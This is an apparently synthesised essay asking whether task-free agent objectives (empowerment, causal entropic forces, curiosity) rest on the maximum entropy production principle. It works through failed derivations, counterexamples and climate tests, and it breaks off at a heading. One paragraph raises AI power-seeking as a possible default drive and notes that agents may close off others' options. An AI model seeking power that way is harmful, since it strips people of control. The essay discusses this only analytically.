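# Whether empowerment, causal-entropy and curiosity objectives rest on sound physical principles

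## The question and the ideas it needs

Empowerment, causal entropic forces and curiosity objectives are goals that can be given to an artificial agent without specifying a task. An agent that maximises empowerment seeks situations where its actions could most affect what it later senses. A causal entropic force pushes a system toward states that leave open the greatest variety of futures. A curiosity objective rewards an agent for gaining information, for getting better at prediction, or for encountering what it failed to predict. Some researchers present such objectives as more than engineering and connect them with thermodynamics, the physics of heat and irreversible change. The principle at issue is maximum entropy production (MEP), the disputed idea that a driven system (one that an outside source keeps out of equilibrium) settles into a state where it produces entropy as fast as its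 constraints allow.

Two publications of the same year treat that connection very differently. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) start from the physical premise that a system out of equilibrium has a "bias towards maximum instantaneous entropy production". They state this premise in half a sentence and support it with a citation. They then extend the bias from the present instant to a horizon (the distance into the future that an objective covers), which leads them to the entropy of whole future paths and to a force that favours diverse futures. They suggest that the result might be a "potentially universal" thermodynamic model of adaptive behaviour.

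In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) base their case for empowerment on biological hypotheses about how organisms sense and act. They would also like a justification from physics, and they think the same premise, maximum entropy production (MEP), might provide one. But the derivation of MEP from first principles "remains elusive", and the attempts so far were "unsuccessful". If MEP were derived, they write, the work of Wissner-Gross and Freer would show how a simpler "proto-empowerment" could emerge below the level of biology.

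The two groups disagree about whether physics has established MEP, but they agree that if it held, a drive toward open futures would follow. That inference also needs checking, because MEP concerns how fast a system produces entropy, while the objectives concern what could happen to an agent later. Explaining how far apart these are requires some vocabulary.

### Agents, rewards and intrinsic motivation

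An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. In a maze Salge and colleagues use as an example, the agent occupies one square of a grid and at each step moves north, east, south or west, or stays put. Its policy is the rule that turns what it senses into an action, or into probabilities over actions. A reward is a number the agent receives after a step. A designer who wants the agent at the exit would set the reward to 1 there and 0 everywhere else, and a learning agent would adjust its policy to collect as much reward as it could.

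Intrinsic motivation replaces the reward for reaching a chosen goal with one computed from the relation between the agent and its environment. On a grid, for example, the designer might reward the agent for standing where it could reach many squares within five moves, or for entering a square whose contents it predicted badly.

Salge and colleagues introduce the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle at hand, and they don't calculate how it would affect their survival. They rely on some internal stand-in for "being prepared". Pain is also a stand-in for survival, but it responds to particular harms. A burned animal, for example, withdraws from the fire without considering its risk of death. A well-fed animal in no pain may still explore, and the formal objectives are meant to capture this second kind of urge.

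### Entropy as uncertainty

Shannon entropy is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has zero. The formula has no term for heat or energy.

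Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose an agent picks one of two buttons at random and a lamp then turns red or green. If the left button always gives red and the right always green, button and lamp share 1 bit. If faulty wiring swaps the colour one time in ten, they share 0.53 bits. If somebody cuts the wires and the lamp changes colour at random, they share nothing, although the lamp's own entropy is still a full bit. A varied future, in other words, need not be a future that the agent controls. Empowerment builds on mutual information, and a causal entropic force on the variety of futures, so the two can part company wherever there is noise.

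### Entropy as a physical quantity

Thermodynamic entropy is a property of matter, measured in joules per kelvin. In the 1850s, Rudolf Clausius defined its change as the heat that enters a body divided by the body's temperature, for a process slow enough to be reversible. Ludwig Boltzmann later related the entropy of a state to the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside, with more arrangements meaning higher entropy. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (Chakraborty, 2026) illustrates this with a box of 100 coins. Only one arrangement is all heads, while about 10^29 are evenly split. Shaking a box of all heads therefore produces a mixture, and further shaking almost never restores all heads.

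*The foundations of statistical physics* (Pachter, Yang and Dill, 2023) shows that for slow, reversible changes between equilibrium states, the change in Clausius's entropy equals the change in the largest Shannon-type entropy consistent with the known averages. The equality does not hold outside those conditions, where the two quantities have only the name "entropy" in common.

Entropy production is the rate at which an irreversible process creates thermodynamic entropy. If 12 joules of heat flow each second through a metal rod from an end at 400 kelvin to an end at 300 kelvin, the hot end gives up 12/400 = 0.03 joules per kelvin of entropy each second and the cold end receives 12/300 = 0.04. The extra 0.01 is new entropy. Hogan's *Heat Transfer and The Second Law* gives the general result as the heat flow multiplied by (1/T₂ − 1/T₁), where T₁ is the temperature of the hot end and T₂ that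 of the cold end. This is never negative, because heat flows from hot to cold. For other irreversible processes, entropy production is also a flux times the force that drives it, and Chakraborty adds these products when several processes run at once. At equilibrium every flux and force is zero, so entropy production is zero too.

Fourier's law makes the heat flow in the rod proportional to the temperature difference, and the material and dimensions fix the ratio, so there is nothing to maximise. MEP can add something only where the known constraints seem to allow several flows, as in a fluid heated from below, which might carry heat by conduction or by various patterns of convection. *Jaynes' MaxEnt, Steady State Flow Systems and the Maximum Entropy Production Principle* (2009) gives the usual formulation, that a flow system with many degrees of freedom, under fixed flows or fixed gradients,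 tends toward the steady state that produces the most entropy. If the force is fixed, this means the flow becomes as large as it can. The paper is sympathetic to the principle but places it outside present-day thermodynamics. A later review by a leading advocate, *Maximum entropy production principle* (2021), calls it "extremely effective" in nonequilibrium problems.

### Inferring states and inferring paths

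In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed using entropy to assign probabilities when someone knows only a few averages about a system. Maximum-entropy inference selects the distribution with the greatest Shannon entropy from all those that fit the averages. Any other choice would assume information that the person doesn't have. Under total ignorance the rule gives equal probabilities, which Jaynes regarded as the least prejudiced assignment, according to *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*.

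With no information about a six-sided die, the rule gives each face a probability of one sixth. If the average throw is known to be 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the rule gives about 5 per cent to a one and 35 per cent to a six, with each number roughly 1.45 times as probable as the next lower one. The same calculation with energies in place of spots gives the Boltzmann distribution, the central formula of equilibrium physics. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) notes that Jaynes saw the method as information theory applied to physics, not as something fundamentally physical.

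Maximum caliber applies the same rule to trajectories. It maximises the path entropy, which is the Shannon entropy of the distribution over all the trajectories the system might follow between a start and an end time. Dixit, Wagoner and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Caliber*, give the example of estimating the traffic flow along each road from the average number of cars that travel from Chicago to New York in a year.

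In a smaller case, a particle either hops or stays at each of two clock ticks, so it has four possible paths. The only known fact is that it makes half a hop on average. Maximum caliber assigns a probability of 9/16 to staying twice, 3/16 to each path with one hop and 1/16 to hopping twice. The ticks are independent under this distribution, although independence was not an assumption. A distribution with 3/4 on staying twice and 1/4 on hopping twice would fit the average equally well, but it has half the path entropy (0.81 bits instead of 1.62) and contains a correlation between the ticks for which there is no evidence.

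Path entropy and entropy production are different quantities that tend to be confused in the argument from physics to agents. Pachter and colleagues define entropy production, for processes in general, by how well one can tell a process from its own time reversal. Consider a pollen grain in still water at a uniform temperature. Its possible paths over the next minute vary enormously, so its path entropy is large. But a film of the grain looks just as natural run backward, so its entropy production is zero. *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* (2021) warns against this confusion, between maximum entropy production (MEP) as climate scientists use it and maximum caliber.

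### Three things called a variational principle

A variational principle states that the actual, most probable or chosen behaviour is the one that makes some quantity largest, smallest or stationary (unchanged, to first order, by small changes in the behaviour). A principle about actual behaviour is a law of nature, one about the most probable behaviour is a rule of inference, and one about chosen behaviour is a design decision, and each can go wrong in a different way.

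Least action is a physical law, so a wrong prediction would refute it. For each path a ball could take from hand to ground in a given time, the action is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up moment by moment. The ball follows a path for which the action is stationary. A little calculus shows that this is equivalent to Newton's equation of motion, so a ball that landed somewhere other than predicted would refute both. *Do Nonequilibrium Processes Have Features in Common?* (2007) treats MEP as the same kind of principle, comparing it to Fermat's principle that light takes the quickest route, and adds that such a principle cannot be proved. If so, the case for MEP has to come from its predictions.

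Jaynes's rule makes predictions only after a modeller supplies the possible states, their starting probabilities and the constraints. When a prediction disagrees with experiment, Pachter and colleagues hold that the modeller has to find a better model. In their example, a ball falls through a viscous liquid, then through a thicker one under a larger force, at the same average speed. A model constrained only by average speed cannot distinguish the two cases because it omits the heat dissipated. Inference fails when constraints are wrong or missing, and these failures don't count against the rule itself. That is acceptable for a method, but it means the rule alone is no evidence that physical systems tend toward anything in particular.

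An inference about paths can look mathematically just like a law of motion. *Newtonian Dynamics from the principle of Maximum Caliber* (2013) points out that every maximum-caliber solution has a most probable trajectory that extremises some quantity analogous to an action. Maximum entropy production (MEP) has been presented as both a law and a form of inference. *Fact-checking Ziegler's maximum entropy production principle beyond the linear regime* (2013) lists five claims called MEP, including that a system's state tends to a maximum of entropy production, that the probabilities of paths maximise entropy production, and that MEP is an inferential algorithm. An argument for the last of these claims would not support the others.

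An objective that a designer chooses fails when it produces behaviour that nobody wanted. The objective itself is neither true nor false, so this can happen without any law of physics or any inference failing. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state somebody wants it to reach if that state is not a highly empowered one. For example, a robot's charger might stand at the end of a narrow dead-end corridor. If the objective covers only the next few moves, the robot may well stay in the open hall, where it can go anywhere, until its battery dies.

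The same distinction applies to what a successful experiment can show. When Wissner-Gross and Freer applied a causal entropic force to a simulated cart, the cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it. The result is impressive as a test of a design, but it would be evidence about nature only if carts did this without a programmer adding the force.

### What there is to settle

One way to test whether these objectives depend on MEP is to imagine that an experiment refuted every version of the principle. We can then ask whether anyone would have to redefine empowerment, causal entropic forces or curiosity rewards, whether an agent that runs on one of them would behave differently, and which claims made for these objectives would lose their support. The answers may differ, since the refutation could leave a definition intact but undermine the claim that nature pursues the same objective.

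The other question is whether any of this bears on how artificial agents behave. A default drive is one that agents supposedly acquire without anyone giving it to them. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes. If driven matter in general moved toward states with many possible futures, power-seeking might look like a physical tendency that no designer could entirely remove. Without that premise, the case for default drives has to rest on other grounds, such as the usefulness of open options for almost any goal. Either way, safety needs a separate argument. An objective soundly derived from thermodynamics could still be harmful, because an agent can keep its own options open by closing off someone else's.

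## Maximum entropy production and the attempt to prove it

A proof of maximum entropy production (MEP) has to specify what the principle maximises, what may vary and what stays fixed. In *Beyond the Second Law* (2014), Dewar, Lineweaver and colleagues sort nine principles of nonequilibrium physics by how they answer these questions. They warn that without the answers, the potential for "confusing apples with pears is essentially infinite". Versions of MEP differ in their answers, and the best-supported version predicts the least about where a system ends up.

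### Versions that share a name

Ziegler's principle concerns the law that connects fluxes with forces inside a material, such as how fast a metal deforms under a given stress. It holds the forces fixed and assumes that the fluxes alone determine the entropy production. Suppose two fluxes J₁ and J₂ produce entropy at the rate J₁² + 2J₂², and the force on each is 2. Entropy production must also equal the sum of each flux times its force, which is 2J₁ + 2J₂. Many pairs of fluxes satisfy this balance, including (2, 0), which produces 4 units of entropy, and (2, 1), which produces 6, the maximum. Ziegler's principle therefore selects (2, 1). Two ordinary linear laws (J₁ equal to its force, J₂ equal to half its force) give the same answer.

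The principle has an equivalent geometric form called orthogonality. On a map with the two fluxes as coordinates and entropy production as the height, the force points uphill, at right angles to the contour line. Matteo Polettini, in *Fact-checking Ziegler's maximum entropy production principle beyond the linear regime*, proves this near equilibrium, where fluxes are proportional to forces. There it amounts to a symmetry that Lars Onsager had found, which means that if a temperature difference drives an electric current through a material, a voltage drives a heat flow with the same coefficient. At fixed forces, any departure from this symmetry lowers the entropy production. This version is sound near equilibrium, but it describes how a material responds to forces and does not determine which state the system settles into.

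The climate scientist Garth Paltridge used a different version in the 1970s to choose among steady states. Dewar (2003), in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem*, illustrates it with a planet made of two boxes. Sunlight enters only the tropical box, some heat flows to the polar box, and both radiate to space. Energy balance alone allows any heat flow between the boxes from zero up to half the incoming sunlight. Entropy production is zero at both limits, because there is no flux at the lower one and no force at the upper one, where the boxes have the same temperature. It peaks at a flow of about 20 per cent of the sunlight, which is the flow the principle predicts. In this version, neither the flux nor the force is fixed, and energy balance is the only constraint.

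Some advocates apply MEP to relaxation, holding that a system approaches its state of greatest entropy along the shortest possible path. This version of MEP is the closest to Wissner-Gross and Freer's starting premise. Seleznev and Martyushev (2011), in *Fluctuations, Trajectory Entropy, and Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production*, study this kind of relaxation by relating the entropy of an isolated system's trajectories to its fluxes. Their calculation is for a small deviation from equilibrium in two parameters, so it does not cover the strongly driven systems to which people most want to apply the principle.

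### Minimum entropy production

Ilya Prigogine's theorem of *minimum* entropy production seems to contradict the principle of maximum entropy production. The theorem applies near equilibrium, to a system where some forces are fixed from outside and others are free to adjust. It states that the steady state produces less entropy than any other state with the same fixed forces.

An electric circuit can settle into the state that produces the least entropy. In a simple example, a 10-volt battery drives current through a 1-ohm resistor and then a 4-ohm resistor. Everything is at the same temperature, so entropy production is proportional to the heat released. If charge at the junction initially splits the voltage evenly, with 5 volts across each resistor, then 5 amperes arrive at the junction, only 1.25 leave, and the circuit gives off 31.25 watts of heat. Charge builds up at the junction and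 shifts the voltages until there are 2 volts across the first resistor and 8 across the second. Both resistors then carry 2 amperes, and the circuit gives off 20 watts, the lowest value possible with this battery and these resistors.

Ziegler's maximum principle can hold for the same circuit because it varies different quantities from the minimum principle. Polettini explains that the minimum principle fixes the response laws (here Ohm's law and the two resistances) and varies the currents, while the maximum principle fixes the steady state and varies the response laws. Paltridge's version compares several possible steady states far from equilibrium, whereas Prigogine's theorem compares the only steady state with the transient states around it.

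So there is no contradiction, but the near-equilibrium theorem counts against a general tendency of driven matter to dissipate as fast as it can. Under that theorem, entropy production falls as the system approaches its steady state. In a linear circuit with fixed batteries, for example, disturbing the steady state raises entropy production, which falls again as the circuit recovers, so it is false that the currents arrange themselves to maximise entropy production.

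### Dewar's argument

Roderick Dewar tried to derive MEP far from equilibrium by applying Jaynes's rule to paths. The same rule yields the Boltzmann distribution, so a successful derivation would give MEP the same standing as ordinary statistical mechanics.

A toy model makes his derivation easier to follow. *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory* (Bruers, 2007) introduced the model, and *Comments on a derivation and application of the "maximum entropy production" principle* (Grinstein and Linsker, 2007) reduced it to a single chain of "spins", or two-valued variables. The model divides a period of time into τ steps. At each step, a small parcel of heat or matter moves either right or left. The net flow f along a path is 1 if every parcel moves right, −1 if every parcel moves left, and 0 if the moves cancel. F is the average of f over all paths.

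If we know only F, the distribution over paths with the greatest entropy gives each path a probability proportional to exp(λf). The number λ makes the average of f equal F, and it plays the role of a thermodynamic force. In the chain, the steps are then independent, and each goes right with probability (1 + F)/2. Dewar's general system exchanges energy and matter with its surroundings, and his constraints are the average densities at the start and the average flows across the boundary. He finds that, apart from a term for the two ends of the path, each path's probability is proportional to exp(τσ/2k), where σ is the rate at which the path produces entropy, τ is its duration and k is Boltzmann's constant.

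**Obtain a fluctuation theorem.** Running a path backward reverses the sign of its entropy production. Dividing the two probabilities gives exp(τσ/k), or for the chain

p(f)/p(−f) = exp(2λf).

This is a fluctuation theorem, a rule for how much less likely a system is to consume entropy than to produce it. With F = 0.5, each step is three times as likely to go right as left, so in a chain of ten steps, eight moves right and two left are 3⁶ = 729 times as probable as the reverse. Physicists had already established fluctuation theorems by other means, in theory, in simulations and in one experiment, so recovering one was a point in favour of Dewar's method. But the theorem compares a flow with its reverse, not one steady state with another, and it doesn't involve maximising anything.

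Dewar tried two routes from there to MEP. In the 2003 paper, he lets the average flows, which the first step had fixed, vary and looks for those that give the largest path entropy. Path entropy is roughly the logarithm of the number of paths that share the average behaviour. Dewar assumes that this number increases with entropy production. If it does, the flows with the largest path entropy also have the largest entropy production, as MEP claims.

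In the chain, however, the number of paths decreases as the flow gets stronger. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten steps, 252 have no net flow, 45 have a flow of 0.6 and only one has a flow of 1. Because a stronger flow also produces more entropy, path entropy is largest when entropy production is the *smallest* that the constraints allow. Bruers raised this objection, and Dewar later accepted it.

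The other route is in Dewar's *Maximum entropy production and the fluctuation theorem* (2005), and it does without the counting assumption. He approximates the distribution of flows by a Gaussian, a bell curve centred on F:

p(f) ∝ exp(−A(f − F)²/2).

Here A measures how narrow the curve is. For this curve, p(f)/p(−f) = exp(2AFf). The fluctuation theorem gives exp(2λf) for the same ratio, where λ is the force, so Dewar sets λ = AF. With several fluxes, the corresponding relation makes the force point in the direction in which entropy production rises fastest. This is Ziegler's orthogonality, from which Dewar derives MEP. Because A may depend on F, he held that the result covers nonlinear systems far from equilibrium.

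### Where the Gaussian fails

Grinstein and Linsker located the error in the step that combines the bell curve with the fluctuation theorem. A bell curve approximates the distribution well near its centre, F. The fluctuation theorem involves the probabilities at f and −f. These two values are both near F only if F is close to zero, which means the system is close to equilibrium.

In the ten-step chain with F = 0.5, the bell curve fits well around 0.5 but poorly at −0.6, which is far out in its tail. According to the curve, a flow of 0.6 is about 2,981 times as probable as a flow of −0.6, but the true ratio is 729.

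The chain is simple enough to solve exactly. The true force per step is arctanh F, which is half the logarithm of the odds that a step is to the right. Dewar's relation gives F/(1 − F²) instead.

| Average flow F | Steps that go right | True force per step | Force per step from Dewar's relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.549 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 1.47 | 4.74 |

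At F = 0.1 the difference hardly matters. At F = 0.9 there are 19 steps to the right for every step to the left, whereas a force of 4.74 would imply about 13,000.

A better-shaped curve would not fix Dewar's relation, λ = AF. Since A is the rate at which λ grows with F, the relation requires λ to equal F times that rate. Only a straight line through the origin satisfies this, so the relation holds only where force is proportional to flux, the linear case that Dewar meant to go beyond.

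Without the faulty step, orthogonality and MEP no longer follow. Jaynes's rule still guarantees a similar result, that the force points in the direction in which *path entropy* falls fastest, but only the faulty step connected this result with entropy production. Grinstein and Linsker concluded only that the derivation fails, and left open whether some such principle holds far from equilibrium.

They found a similar mistake in the 2003 paper's treatment of self-organised criticality, the tendency of some slowly driven systems, such as sandpiles, to produce avalanches of every size. Dewar had derived fluctuations that grow without limit as the driving slows. To get this result, he used a quadratic approximation for large flows, although it was justified only near the average. When the next terms in the same formula are kept, the fluctuations stay finite.

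### Objections to the principle and to the starting point

Apart from the flaw in the proof, Polettini gives a simple reason to doubt that orthogonality itself holds far from equilibrium. The example is two separate pipes, one with smooth flow at rate J₁ and one with turbulent flow at rate J₂. The pressure loss, which acts as the force, is aJ₁ in the smooth pipe and bJ₂² in the turbulent one, where a and b are constants. Total entropy production is proportional to aJ₁² + bJ₂³, whose slope is 2aJ₁ with respect to J₁ and 3bJ₂² with respect to J₂. Orthogonality requires the ratio of force to slope to be the same in both pipes. The ratio is one half in the smooth pipe and one third in the turbulent one, and nothing could make the two equal because the pipes are independent.

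Polettini's main counterexample comes from the standard thermodynamics of random jumps. A system moves among three states, with equal rates between every pair. If one population starts 10 per cent above its equilibrium value, another 10 per cent below and the third at equilibrium, the two independent forces are 0.498 and 0.487 of their slopes. With deviations of 50 per cent, the fractions are 0.452 and 0.409. The two fractions converge to one half only as the system approaches equilibrium. Polettini also shows that redefining the fluxes and forces as linear combinations can't remove the violation.

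These examples refute orthogonality as a general law. They do not refute Paltridge's selection among steady states, which is a separate claim and may predict well or badly whether or not anyone can derive it. Bruers had already separated these principles. He distinguished three derivations in Dewar's work and found that they give different results: minimum entropy production, Ziegler's principle for linear systems, and a maximum of the total entropy production in the steady state. Because the same method yields either a minimum or a maximum depending on how it is set up, it does not yet explain either result.

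Paquette (2010), in *Comment on an information theoretic approach to the study of non-equilibrium steady states*, objects to an earlier step in Dewar's argument, the path distribution from which the rest follows. Dewar constrains only the starting state and the average flows, so any two paths that agree on these must be equally probable, even if the system's energy fluctuates wildly along one and barely changes along the other.

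Paquette tests this on a particle that jiggles in a fluid. Consider paths on which the particle starts at rest, speeds up, slows down and ends at rest. They all have the same initial energy and zero average energy flow, so Dewar's formula makes them equally probable. But a larger excursion needs stronger random kicks from the fluid, and the logarithm of its probability falls with the square of the peak momentum. If the kicks needed for one excursion reduce its probability by a factor of e, those needed for an excursion twice as large reduce it by a factor of e⁴, which makes the larger one about 20 times less likely. The problem remains when a constant driving force keeps the particle out of equilibrium.

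Dewar holds that a failed prediction reveals a missing constraint, so he could respond by adding that constraint and maximising path entropy again. That would save the method, but not obviously the conclusion, because the path probabilities would no longer have to depend on entropy production in the way the proof needs. Paquette objects that no general principle identifies the right constraints far from equilibrium. Polettini adds that for a large class of random processes, the true distribution over paths maximises path entropy under suitable constraints, yet MEP still does not follow.

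### Later derivations

*The Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, by Dyke and Kleidon, described the derivation as "an ongoing project" in 2010. Dyke and Kleidon are sympathetic to MEP, but they point out that its users apply it to "sufficiently complex" systems without being able to say how complex a system must be. Dewar had by then recast MEP as a method of inference. Robert Niven derived MEP in 2009 by assuming that entropy production increases when a system moves from one steady state to another, but he did not specify when that assumption holds. Nathaniel Virgo's 2010 argument assumed an unproven link between thermodynamic entropy now and Shannon entropy given what was known earlier.

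Dewar and Maritan (2014), in *A Theoretical Basis for Maximum Entropy Production*, assess both of those attempts and concede the flaws in Dewar's own. They call the 2003 assumption about the number of paths ad hoc, and they agree that the 2005 argument works only close to equilibrium. Their new derivation begins with a few balance conditions, such as conservation of energy across a whole planet. Among the states that satisfy these conditions, they pick a "basal" state with the least irreversibility, which they measure by how much the probabilities of flows differ from those of the reversed flows. In a fluid heated from below, the basal state is the one where heat moves only by conduction.

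Maximising entropy under the balance conditions alone selects the basal state, and so gives *minimum* entropy production, as Bruers had found. Dewar and Maritan also require that strong driving has made the basal state unstable. They argue that, with that state excluded, the calculation selects the state of greatest irreversibility, and that no intermediate state is a solution.

The jump from one extreme to the other is questionable. If entropy is highest in the basal state, excluding that state would seem to favour its closest neighbours, which are only slightly more irreversible. Dewar and Maritan reach maximum irreversibility by placing an upper limit on it, arguing that the solution must sit at this limit, and then raising the limit as far as the balance conditions permit. It is hard to see why the solution should sit at the limit when states of higher entropy lie near the excluded one.

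Even if the argument is correct, it supports a more modest principle than the one people usually cite. Dewar and Maritan find that the form of entropy production that is maximised depends on the balance conditions the modeller chooses. For a simple planetary model, it is the entropy produced by heat flowing from equator to poles, and for a sheared fluid, it is the friction in the average flow. The result also depends on an unstable basal state, so it does not show that all driven matter tends to dissipate rapidly.

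In another chapter of the volume edited by Dewar and colleagues, James Reid and three co-authors report particle simulations in which the dissipation of a driven system often peaks and then settles at a lower steady value. They also discuss heat flow along a one-dimensional lattice, which has two possible steady states: ordinary diffusion, and a soliton, a pulse that keeps its shape. They reason that whichever state dissipates more should do so at every strength of driving, so MEP should always select the same one, but the soliton forms only when the driving is strong. They do not regard this as a refutation, because Dewar and Maritan's version applies only under strong driving, but they consider it an open question whether MEP can be established even as a useful approximation.

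Dewar co-wrote the volume's overview chapter, which still refers to "the absence of an accepted theoretical basis" for MEP. Researchers have since proposed further derivations, but none has been generally accepted.

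## How maximum entropy production has fared in tests, and two ways to read it

Maximum entropy production (MEP) has no accepted derivation, so the case for it depends on its predictions. A useful test needs a system that could have produced entropy at many different rates, and a maximum that researchers can calculate before they know the observed rate. The Earth's climate was an early candidate and is still the source of the principle's best-known success.

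### Climates

*The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics*, by Martin Singh and Morgan O'Neill, describes a 1975 model in which Paltridge divided the Earth into ten boxes from pole to pole. Each box had four unknowns: its cloud cover, its surface temperature, the heat that rose from its surface through evaporation and warm air, and the net heat it gained from its neighbours. Energy had to balance in the ocean and at the top of the atmosphere, and a formula governed the rising heat. These three conditions were too few to determine four unknowns, so the heat transport between boxes could not be calculated from them alone.

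Paltridge chose the transport that minimised the planet's net intake of entropy. The Earth sends far more entropy to space than it receives, so this intake is negative, and minimising it means maximising net export. In a steady state, net export equals the entropy the planet produces, so the rule amounts to maximising entropy production, as Rodgers pointed out in 1976.

The calculated heat transport was realistic. In 1978 Paltridge extended the model to two dimensions, with 380 heat flows between boxes. Singh and O'Neill call the result "a surprisingly good fit" to the observed patterns of temperature and cloud. But the model used observed values for how much sunlight each region reflects, and Mobbs argued in 1982 that this input probably explains the fit. Even with this input, the calculated ocean heat transport was quite different from observations in some regions.

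Other planets are a harder test because the method was not developed on them. In 2001, Ralph Lorenz and colleagues applied it to heat transport between latitudes on Titan, Mars and the Earth, and reported agreement with the observed temperature contrasts. As with Dewar's two-box planet, the predicted heat flow lies between zero and the flow that would even out the temperatures. If each extra unit of transport narrows the temperature difference by the same amount, the predicted difference is roughly half of what sunlight alone would create.

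Paltridge's model needs very little information, which is both its appeal and its weakness. The calculation does not depend on the atmosphere's thickness or the planet's size or rotation rate. Rodgers objected in 1976 that such a simple model ought to work on other planets too, yet would clearly fail on Mercury or Mars. Mercury has too little air to carry the heat flow that would maximise entropy production. A modeller can add the missing facts as constraints, but each one leaves less for the principle to determine, and enough of them would leave nothing to maximise.

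All these calculations deal with horizontal heat transport between latitudes. Vertical transport accounts for the vast majority of the entropy that the Earth produces, and MEP often gives impossible answers for it. Some of the predicted atmospheres have dense air above lighter air, which would overturn. Others contain layers that destroy entropy, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

Predicting climates other than today's has also been a problem. Grassl found in 1981 that Paltridge's procedure predicted negligible polar warming if carbon dioxide doubled. The model may have caused that failure, because it left out the extra sunlight that the surface absorbs when ice melts. But when Paltridge and colleagues added a feedback from water vapour in 2007, doubling carbon dioxide led to an implausible loss of cloud. In 1990, Gerard and colleagues studied the distant past and got results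 that fit long periods of steady temperature but not the ice ages.

A 2003 test by Kleidon and colleagues shows how much the result of an MEP test depends on what the modeller allows to vary. They used MEP to find the "correct" strength of surface friction in a simplified global model where friction was the only source of entropy. But real surface friction depends on the roughness of the ground and the position of the oceans, and it is hard to see how the winds could set either.

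Singh and O'Neill conclude that the validity and usefulness of maximum entropy production "remain aspirational". Paltridge (2009) similarly wrote, in *A Story and a Recommendation about the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production*, that the principle "has yet to become remarkable for its practical applications".

### A counterexample and the defenders' reply

Climate is so complex that a failed prediction could always be the fault of the climate model. Equations that can be analysed exactly or almost exactly leave less room for that explanation. Di Vita (2014), in *On a necessary criterion for stability of steady solutions*, offers a counterexample based on the complex Ginzburg-Landau equation, which describes how weak waves and oscillations develop across an extended medium, such as a chemical mixture that has just begun to oscillate.

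Di Vita starts with filaments of electric current in a dense plasma. A stable steady state there has the least heating from electrical resistance and friction and, because the temperature is nearly uniform, also the least entropy production. Di Vita then turns the plasma's steady-state equations into those of the Ginzburg-Landau equation, using some approximations and a series of scale changes that leave total entropy production unaltered. The stability condition carries over, so a stable solution must be at a *minimum* of entropy production. In a medium that can either be still or oscillate steadily, both states are local minima, and the maxima are unstable.

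This is a theoretical mapping, not an experiment, and it relies on ignoring several terms assumed to be small. But if it is right, MEP fails for a very common type of equation.

Martyushev and Seleznev (2013), in *The restrictions of the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, had already answered counterexamples of this kind in general terms. They hold that Ziegler's version of MEP fixes only the local relation between forces and fluxes. That relation, together with conservation laws, gives the equations for how heat, matter or charge moves, but entropy production may change in any way along the solutions of those equations. On this view, the stability of a Ginzburg-Landau solution lies outside the principle's domain because it concerns the behavior of solutions.

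Another of their restrictions excludes what Ziegler called compound processes, where the total entropy production is the sum of parts that do not influence each other. Polettini's two independent pipes are a compound process, so the restriction also excludes that counterexample. One can check before an experiment whether the parts interact, so the restriction isn't an empty excuse.

But this defence means that MEP's most prominent defenders can't count its most famous success, Paltridge's climate model, as straightforward support. If MEP is local, it doesn't justify adding up entropy production over a whole planet and maximising the total, as Paltridge did. Martyushev and Seleznev admit that they have no final answer to why this worked. They suggest that forces and fluxes in the model were close to proportional, in which case the local and global calculations might agree, but they warn that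 the global one may give wrong results elsewhere.

They also propose a generalised principle, under which a system maximises local entropy production at each level of its development. Their example is a crystal growing from a solution. Past a certain size, its regular shape becomes unstable and it starts to branch, and they report that this transition maximises local entropy production. Because the generalised principle concerns which state a system ends up in, it is much closer to what people usually want from MEP and more open to counterexamples.

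### Which of two states a system prefers

The best theoretical evidence for selection of that kind comes from Endres (2017), *Entropy production selects nonequilibrium states in multistable systems*. Endres studied the Schlögl model, a pair of reversible reactions that convert substance A into substance B through a third substance, X. If something outside the system keeps A and B at constant levels, X can settle at either a low or a high concentration, and random fluctuations sometimes switch it between the two.

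Critics had used this model against MEP. The high state always produces more entropy than the low one, but in a large volume the system is more likely to be in the low state when the concentration of B is below about 3.65 (in the model's units) and in the high state when it is above. Neither a maximum nor a minimum entropy production principle predicts the more likely state at every concentration.

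Endres replies that the critics mixed two descriptions of the system. They took entropy production from equations that ignore random fluctuations and the probabilities of the two states from equations that include them, and the two sets of equations can give very different results. When Endres calculated both quantities from the equations with fluctuations, the more probable state also had the greater entropy production, apart from a small discrepancy near the switch.

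However, the calculation partly builds in this agreement. Endres's figure for each state is approximately the state's entropy production rate multiplied by the probability that the system is in that state. Suppose the low state produces 1 unit and the high state 3. If the system spends 90 per cent of its time in the low state, the figures are 0.9 for the low state and 0.3 for the high one, so the low state ranks first because it is common. With these rates, the ranking would fail to pick the more common state only if the system spent between 50 and 75 per cent of its time in the low state. Explaining why a system prefers one state requires the unweighted rates, and the critics' objection still applies to those.

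Endres also gives a more general argument based on maximum caliber. In it, the probability of a path depends on how much entropy the path produces, as well as on terms for the ordinary dynamics and for noise. It follows that "all else being equal" a system favours the steady state with the highest entropy production. This is a real result, but it concerns one influence among several, and the others need not be equal. Endres notes that in the Schlögl model, the approximation behind the general argument selects the high state, whereas the exact calculation has the system switch from low to high.

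Martyushev and Seleznev would not accept the Schlögl model as a test, since they regard its reactions as separate parts of a compound process. A defender of MEP who dismisses the critics' result for this reason has to give up Endres's result too.

### Silver particles in competition

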